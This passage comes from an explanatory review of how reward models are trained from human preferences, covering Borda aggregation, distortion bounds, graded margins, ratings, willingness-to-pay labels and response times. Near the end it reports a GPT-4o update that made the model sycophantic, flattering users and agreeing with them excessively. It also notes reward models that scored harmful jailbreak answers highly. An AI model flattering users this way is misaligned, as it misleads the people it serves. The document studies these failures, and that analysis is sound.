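With only A and B in the data, A gets the higher score. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, gives B the higher score, even though nobody has changed their preference between A and B.

The Borda order matches the order of average value whenever people's deviations from the average are independent, follow the same distribution for every answer, and can differ between answers by small amounts. The grant example doesn't meet these conditions, because students differ much more about grants than about most other advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no fixed method can recover the order of average values from pooled comparisons in every case, however many comparisons it uses.

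Comparison data can also leave out which criterion the annotators used. In one public dataset, annotators judged half the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on pairs of safe and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the combined one in 25.1%. Using only the harmlessness half would not solve the problem, because that model did no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answers to ordinary requests.

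### How much value pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve to the average utility of the trained model. A distortion of 2 means that the trained model may achieve only half of that highest average utility. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model, and that the number of people who give judgments is unlimited.

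Let *b* be how strongly choices depend on utility, so that a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 with probability σ(*b*). If each person judges only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

*D* = (*b*/2) × (1 + e^(−*b*))/(1 − e^(−*b*)).

Ordinary reward-model training, with no penalty for diverging from the reference model, has a distortion of at most *D*². For large *b*, its distortion is at least about *b*, which is roughly twice the best possible.

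| *b* | Picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, *D* | Upper limit for ordinary training, *D*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | more than 99.99% | 5.0 | 25 |

An example with *b* = 5 shows why some loss is unavoidable. About 9% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 91% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.04. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority nearly always picks it, and the majority picks the other answer slightly more often than not. These effects balance, so every pair of answers splits 50:50, whichever answer is special. The special answer has an average utility of 0.092, compared with 0.036 for each of the others, but nothing in the judgments identifies it, so no method is likely to find it among many answers.

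These ratios depend on the zero point. Adding 1 to every utility in the example would change the averages to 1.092 and 1.036, making the special answer 5% better instead of two and a half times as good. The results also assume that a utility of 1 means the same for one person as for another. They show how much value could be lost if utilities have a common scale with a meaningful zero, which the judgments can't establish. They are also worst cases, so the typical loss may be much smaller.

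The penalty for moving away from the reference model can greatly increase the worst-case distortion of ordinary training, which can then grow exponentially with *b*. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most people like answer X best and slightly prefer Y to Z, while a tiny minority loves Z. Nearly all the comparisons involve X. Because of the minority's votes, Z beats X slightly more often than Y does, so Z gets a higher score than Y. This would do no harm if the trained model could give X, which scores highest. But the reference model almost never gives X, and the penalty keeps the trained model from giving it much more often, so training shifts the model towards Z, which is worth nothing to almost everyone.

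An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback avoids this. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds *D*, with or without the penalty. Since *D* is the best possible guarantee when each person judges one pair, a better guarantee requires more information.

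One source is information about the users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give different answers to different, possibly overlapping groups of users and extend the guarantee to every group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model can give, the group's distortion approaches 1. The researchers tested their method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. But the groups have to be related to what people like. The researchers prove that when they are not, no method can guarantee a distortion below *D*.

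## Collecting strength as well as direction in training data

Besides asking annotators which answer they prefer, developers can ask how much better it is, how good each answer is by itself, or how much money the improvement would be worth. They can also record how long each annotator took to choose. Absolute strength here means how good an answer is, or how much better it is than another, in a unit that stays the same across prompts.

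| Extra information | How it enters training | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Grade, such as "much better" | Larger target for the score gap, or more weight for the pair | Rough size of the gap |
| Rating of each answer | The score has to match the rating | Level and gap, on the rater's own scale |
| Good-or-bad label | Good answers go up, bad ones go down | Zero point |
| Price of the improvement | The score gap has to match the price | Size of the gap across prompts |
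| Agreement or response time | Larger gaps where people agree or choose quickly | Order or size of the gaps, under further assumptions |

### Grades and margins

Meta asked for grades when it trained Llama 2 in 2023. Annotators picked the better answer and said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta then put a margin *m* into the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂) − *m*).

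*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports one set of margins as 3, 2, 1 and 0, with 3 used for a significantly better answer. With that margin, a score gap of 3 gives a loss of 0.69, the same as a gap of 0 without a margin, so training keeps widening the gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3 after its benefit shrank at larger scale, and that developers most commonly reduce graded preferences to a winner and a loser.

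Researchers still use margins. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds them to direct preference optimisation and spaces the grades equally by default. *DesignPref* (2025) applies two margins to designers' judgments of screens, one for "better" and one for "much better". Another approach replaces the annotator's choice with a probability. The last column below gives the Bradley-Terry gap that fits each probability:

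| Grade | Margin | Probability | Gap that fits the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 95% | 2.9 |
| Better | 2 | 85% | 1.7 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 75% | 1.1 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | 65% | 0.6 |

Developers may also multiply each comparison's loss by a weight. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes weights of 10 for "much better", 3 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". A weight of 10 has the same effect as showing the model that comparison ten times. Weighting influences which comparisons the model gets right when it can't fit them all, but it doesn't set a target for the gap between the two scores.

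When a developer assigns a number to each grade of preference, the developer rather than the annotator decides whether a strong preference counts three or ten times as much as a slight one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* calls such methods ad hoc because they include no account of how people assign grades. It favours ordinal regression, which estimates from the data how large a score gap must be before annotators choose a higher grade. This estimate replaces the developer's guess, but it still depends on assumptions about noise.

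One can also ask directly which of two preferences is stronger, much as Lange proposed in the 1930s. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) asks a language model this question. In one of its examples, the prompt asks for a poem about dogs, and the rejected poem describes a cat. The preference against the cat poem should be stronger than a preference between two similar poems about dogs.

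Grades of preference strength may be most useful for identifying judgments that people would repeat. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. Even a reliable grade doesn't show whether either answer is good, since one terrible answer can be much better than another.

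### Rating each answer

When people rate each answer separately from 1 to 7, their ratings can show that both answers are bad. Developers can train a reward model to predict these ratings, usually by minimising the squared error. But the numbers have a fixed meaning only if people use the scale consistently. Whitfill and Slocum object that an answer rated 1 out of 5 isn't one fifth as good as an answer rated 5.

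A simpler option is to have annotators label each answer good or bad. If a reward model predicts the probability of a "good" label as σ(*r*(*x*, *y*)), adding a constant to the scores for one prompt changes its predictions. A score of zero therefore means that people would call the answer good half the time. If annotators knew enough to label both pieces of mushroom advice bad, both would score below zero, while both soup recipes would score above it. The zero point depends on the annotators' standards, which may rise as they get used to better answers.

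Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels. For each answer it calculates log[π(*y*|*x*)/πref(*y*|*x*)], which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. It pushes this number up for good answers and down for bad ones, relative to an average over the model's own answers. KTO can therefore learn from a single bad answer without a better one to compare it with. But the trained model doesn't store a score whose zero point separates good answers from bad ones. Even if people called every possible answer to a prompt good, the model could not make them all more likely, because their probabilities must add up to 1.

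### The case for plain comparisons

Wang and Shah (2019), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that ratings can contain useful information beyond their order, even when people use the scale differently. One reviewer may give every paper at least 6 out of 10 while another never goes above 4, and many researchers conclude that only the order of each person's ratings is worth keeping. But suppose two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random. Neither reviewer has ranked anything, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess which paper is better. A method can improve on guessing by picking the paper with the higher score with a probability that starts at 50% and rises with the difference between the scores.

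In their example, the first reviewer would give the worse paper 1 and the better paper 5, while the second would give them 6 and 8. If the first reviewer gets the worse paper, the scores are 1 and 8, so the better paper scores higher by 7 points. If the first reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 5 and 6, so the worse paper scores higher, but by only 1 point. With one of the rules they suggest, the method picks the better paper 59% of the time. The advantage over guessing can be much smaller, but it exists however the reviewers use the scale, as long as each gives better papers higher scores.

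That condition can fail when people work quickly, as Wang and Shah acknowledge. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected separate ratings and pairwise judgments of the same AI answers. Annotators could call a pair equal, and two identical ratings also counted as a tie. For 500 pairs that people judged, the two methods gave different results 59% of the time:

| | Share of pairs |
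|---|---|
| Same result from both methods | 41% |
| A tie from one method and a winner from the other | 45% |
| Opposite winners | 14% |

Most of these conflicts involve ties, which are likely on a seven-point scale when two answers are similar. When both methods produced a winner, they agreed about two thirds of the time. People also disagree when they use the same method. One annotator's pairwise judgments matched the majority view of three others only 63% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. Much of the conflict between the methods may therefore come from ordinary disagreement over close pairs.

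Some of the difference between ratings and comparisons seems to come from how the question is asked. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its pairwise comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. Human judges then evaluated the picks against answers from a reference model. When the judges chose between answers, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When they rated each answer separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings. A developer who tested only with comparisons would have concluded that comparisons were much better training data than ratings.

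Language models that act as judges have similar problems. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave answers scores that differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10, but it still picked winners, and often picked different ones when asked again. Its separate scores correctly suggested that the answers were similar in quality. But separate scores can be too coarse. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common rating of the same answer, and that two judges gave even rejected answers an average of 7 to 8.

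Model judges may do better if they rate two answers together. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) had models grade answers in 47 language varieties from 1 to 5 for how closely they resembled a native speaker's. The researchers then used the grades to see which answer each model rated higher, or whether it rated them equally. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human result 42% of the time when it graded answers separately and 59% when it saw both. All eight models improved, and seeing a second answer helped more than seeing three graded examples.

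The second answer gives the judge something to compare the first with, as a second dictionary did for the students who valued music dictionaries. However, the people whose grades served as the standard had also seen both answers, so some of the improvement may come from putting the models in the same position as the people. People who saw one answer at a time might have given different grades.

More detailed questions can't help when annotators have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an answer on the spot, especially about values. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. Made-up answers are a problem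 for plain comparisons too, but recording them as precise numbers can make them look like measurements.

### Paying for a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum use two models that differ on two prompts to prove that pairwise judgments alone can't always identify the best model. Suppose the first model gives better medical advice and the second writes a better birthday poem. One developer cares more about the advice and another cares more about the poem, but both agree on which advice and which poem is better. Their pairwise judgments are identical, so any training method that uses only those judgments must give both developers the same model, which will be the wrong one for one of them.

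The proof treats judgments as free of noise, and it shows only that no method can be right for every possible developer. It doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong. Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask how much someone would pay, *w*, to get the better answer *y*₁ instead of *y*₂, and to train the reward model with

loss = (*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂) − *w*)².

If a dollar is always worth the same and there are enough prices, training finds the best available model. A price measures only the difference in value between two answers, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt would fit the prices equally well. Willingness to pay therefore lets developers compare the gaps between answers across prompts, but it doesn't give the scores a zero point.

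For the CardinalPrefs dataset, five labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by Anthropic. They picked the better answer in each pair and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. For some of the data, they instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Entering a number added roughly 6–10% to the time per pair. In one pair with a high price, one answer explained common data structures and the other was an error message. In a pair with a low price, both answers explained the term "nuclear family", one more formally.

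A model trained on the prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which answer won. This shows that the prices were more than noise, although the first model had an advantage because it was trained on the same quantity it had to predict. Whitfill and Slocum also note that the prices don't follow a logistic distribution, and treat this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. That objection seems mistaken, because the model assumes logistic noise in repeated choices within a pair, and assumes nothing about how the gap between answers varies from one pair to another.

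Their first experiment is the most direct test. Labellers judged answers to three prompts, then said which of two complete sets of three answers they preferred, as if choosing between two models. Training on prices favoured the set they preferred, or one they liked equally, in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on wins. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, prices were right 92% of the time and wins 33%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when a labeller was indifferent.)

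The second experiment used simulated preferences, with a reward model standing in for a person. Training on the exact reward gaps produced 50% more reward than training on wins, but people can't report gaps so precisely. The third experiment trained a chatbot on the real prices:

| Measure | Trained on wins | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
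| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the difference was one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on prices made the model better on important pairs and worse on matters of style, as it should. But both models favoured the preferred answer only slightly more than half the time. The advantage of training on prices also varied greatly with β, the penalty for moving away from the reference model. On the price-weighted measure, it was 4 percentage points at the main β, 5 at a higher β and 28 at a lower β. Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for this experiment, so it is promising but much less convincing than the first.

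Differences in wealth distort these prices, just as they distorted the bids for the last cup of coffee. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, which corrects the distortion if wealth multiplies all of a person's prices by the same factor. But this also removes real differences in how much people care, so the dataset has no shared unit for comparing strength of preference between people. They don't need one, because they interpret the prices as estimates of a single developer's preferences.

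Rescaling also can't correct for limited budgets, which shrink the largest gaps between the prices each person gives. Those gaps are the most important ones to get right in training.

The labellers also never had to pay the prices they stated. Whitfill and Slocum defend hypothetical prices by citing a 2005 review by Murphy and colleagues, in which the median stated value was about 1.35 times what people actually paid. Rescaling would remove the error if labellers exaggerated every price by 35%, but not if they exaggerated some prices more than others. A labeller might overstate the value of safer advice, since they can appear responsible without paying for it, and understate the value of entertainment. The first experiment can't rule this out, because the labellers' choices between sets of answers were hypothetical too. Researchers could check by giving labellers a bonus and making them spend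 part of it to get the answers they prefer.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, uses only the order of the strengths. It sorts comparisons into strata, groups in which a signal such as response time should mean roughly the same thing. One stratum might contain a single annotator's judgments, so that a slow reader's choices don't all look like weak preferences. Within each stratum, it ranks the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, then adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero to the bottom of the ranking.

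Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the reward model's score gaps, preferred answer minus rejected answer, for a strong and a weak preference. The model gives their ranking a probability of

[e^(*s*₁)/(e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + 1)] × [e^(*s*₂)/(e^(*s*₂) + 1)],

and training makes this as high as possible. If *s*₁ is 2 and *s*₂ is 1, the probability is 49%. Swapping the two gaps lowers it to 22%, whereas the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would be the same either way. The 1 in each denominator comes from the imaginary comparison, and it pushes both gaps above zero so that the model also learns which answer won. With only one comparison in a stratum, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

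Kaufmann and colleagues test whether a model has learned how far apart items are in value by correlating the absolute difference in true value with the absolute difference in predicted value across many pairs of items. They call this the Pearson distance correlation. A model that learned nothing about distances scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The measure ignores direction, so a model that ranked everything exactly backwards could also score 1. Researchers therefore have to report ordinary accuracy as well. The measure also requires the true values, which are available only in simulations.

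| Test | Strength signal | Real or simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented items | Response time | Simulated | Matched ordinary training with 61–83% of the data |
| Simulated robots and driving | Difference in total reward | Simulated | Generally better, but often within the margin of error |
| Text answers | Agreement among four annotators | Real | 3.0 points better than ordinary training |
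| Text answers | "Slight" or "clear" preference | Real | 0.6 points better, which could be chance |
| Text answers | Response time | Real | Poor |

The text results come from RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better answer. They show that information about preference strength helps a model predict which answer is better, but not that the model learned how much better it is. Agreement was the most useful signal, though it may have worked mainly by identifying the most reliable labels. Agreement also doesn't establish that a preference is strong, since four people can all prefer the same answer when the difference is trivial.

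Response times may have failed because annotators also had to grade their preference, judge several qualities and explain their choice. The recorded times probably reflect this extra work more than the difficulty of choosing.

### Learning from response times

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the drift-diffusion model to add response times to the loss. If a choice of the first answer counts as 1, a choice of the second counts as −1, and the decision threshold is 1, then the reward gap equals the average choice divided by the average response time. Response times help most when the gap is large. A person facing a gap of 3 picks the better answer 99.8% of the time, and doubling the gap raises that to nearly 100%. Detecting this change from choices alone would take more than a thousand of them, but the average response time falls by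 about half.

Each pair usually has only one judgment, so Sawarni and colleagues estimate its average response time from other pairs. They design the loss so that small errors in this estimate hardly affect the rewards. Their method beat training on choices alone in every test, including one with a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. But they simulated all the choices and response times with the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends a similar approach to other models of how people decide.

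Response times might also help when a majority with weak preferences outvotes a minority with strong ones, because the minority should choose faster. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) weight each vote by a function of its response time and prove that the result approaches the average strength of preference as votes accumulate. This holds even if each person votes only once and anonymously. In their model, this weighting also removes the distortion that Gölz and colleagues proved unavoidable with choices alone.

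The proof assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing, which gives their preferences a shared unit. If Felix needs less evidence than Nora, his preferences will look stronger than they are. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and $10 later. They compared its estimates with the average of each person's separately estimated preferences. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the method scored 0.998, compared with about 0.994 using choices alone. The improvement is real but small, and choosing between sums of money takes much less reading than choosing between essays. Standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times.

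### Preferring an answer and continuing to use the product

A person comparing two answers sees them together for a minute, whereas a user may use one assistant for months. In behaviour analysis terms, the comparison is a concurrent schedule and the months of use are closer to a single schedule. Whitfill and Slocum, Kaufmann and colleagues, and Bansal and colleagues all tested their methods against further judgments or benchmarks, but none checked whether people returned to the assistant or were still satisfied with it later.

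OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that the difference matters. In April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter and agree with users far too much, and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The small group of users who tested the update before release seemed to like it.

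Thumbs-up ratings label answers as good or bad, so they can have a zero point, but they can still measure the wrong thing. Users were rating how an answer struck them at the time, and OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users had the flattering model for only a few days, so the episode doesn't show that they would have stopped using it, and some might have used it more.

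Continued use isn't a pure measure of value either. People may return to an assistant because their employer pays for it, because it holds their past conversations, or because they know no alternative. A bad answer can lead to more use than a good one if the person has to ask again. A lonely person may talk to a chatbot every evening and wish they didn't. As with Herrnstein's pigeons, how much people use an assistant depends on what else is available.

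Researchers could separate some of these causes by randomly assigning people to one of two assistants for several weeks. They could record how often people return, whether their tasks succeed, and how satisfied they are a month later. They could also ask how much money people would accept to give up the assistant, and pay some of them to do it. If people return more often to one assistant but would give it up for less money, habit is a more likely explanation than value.
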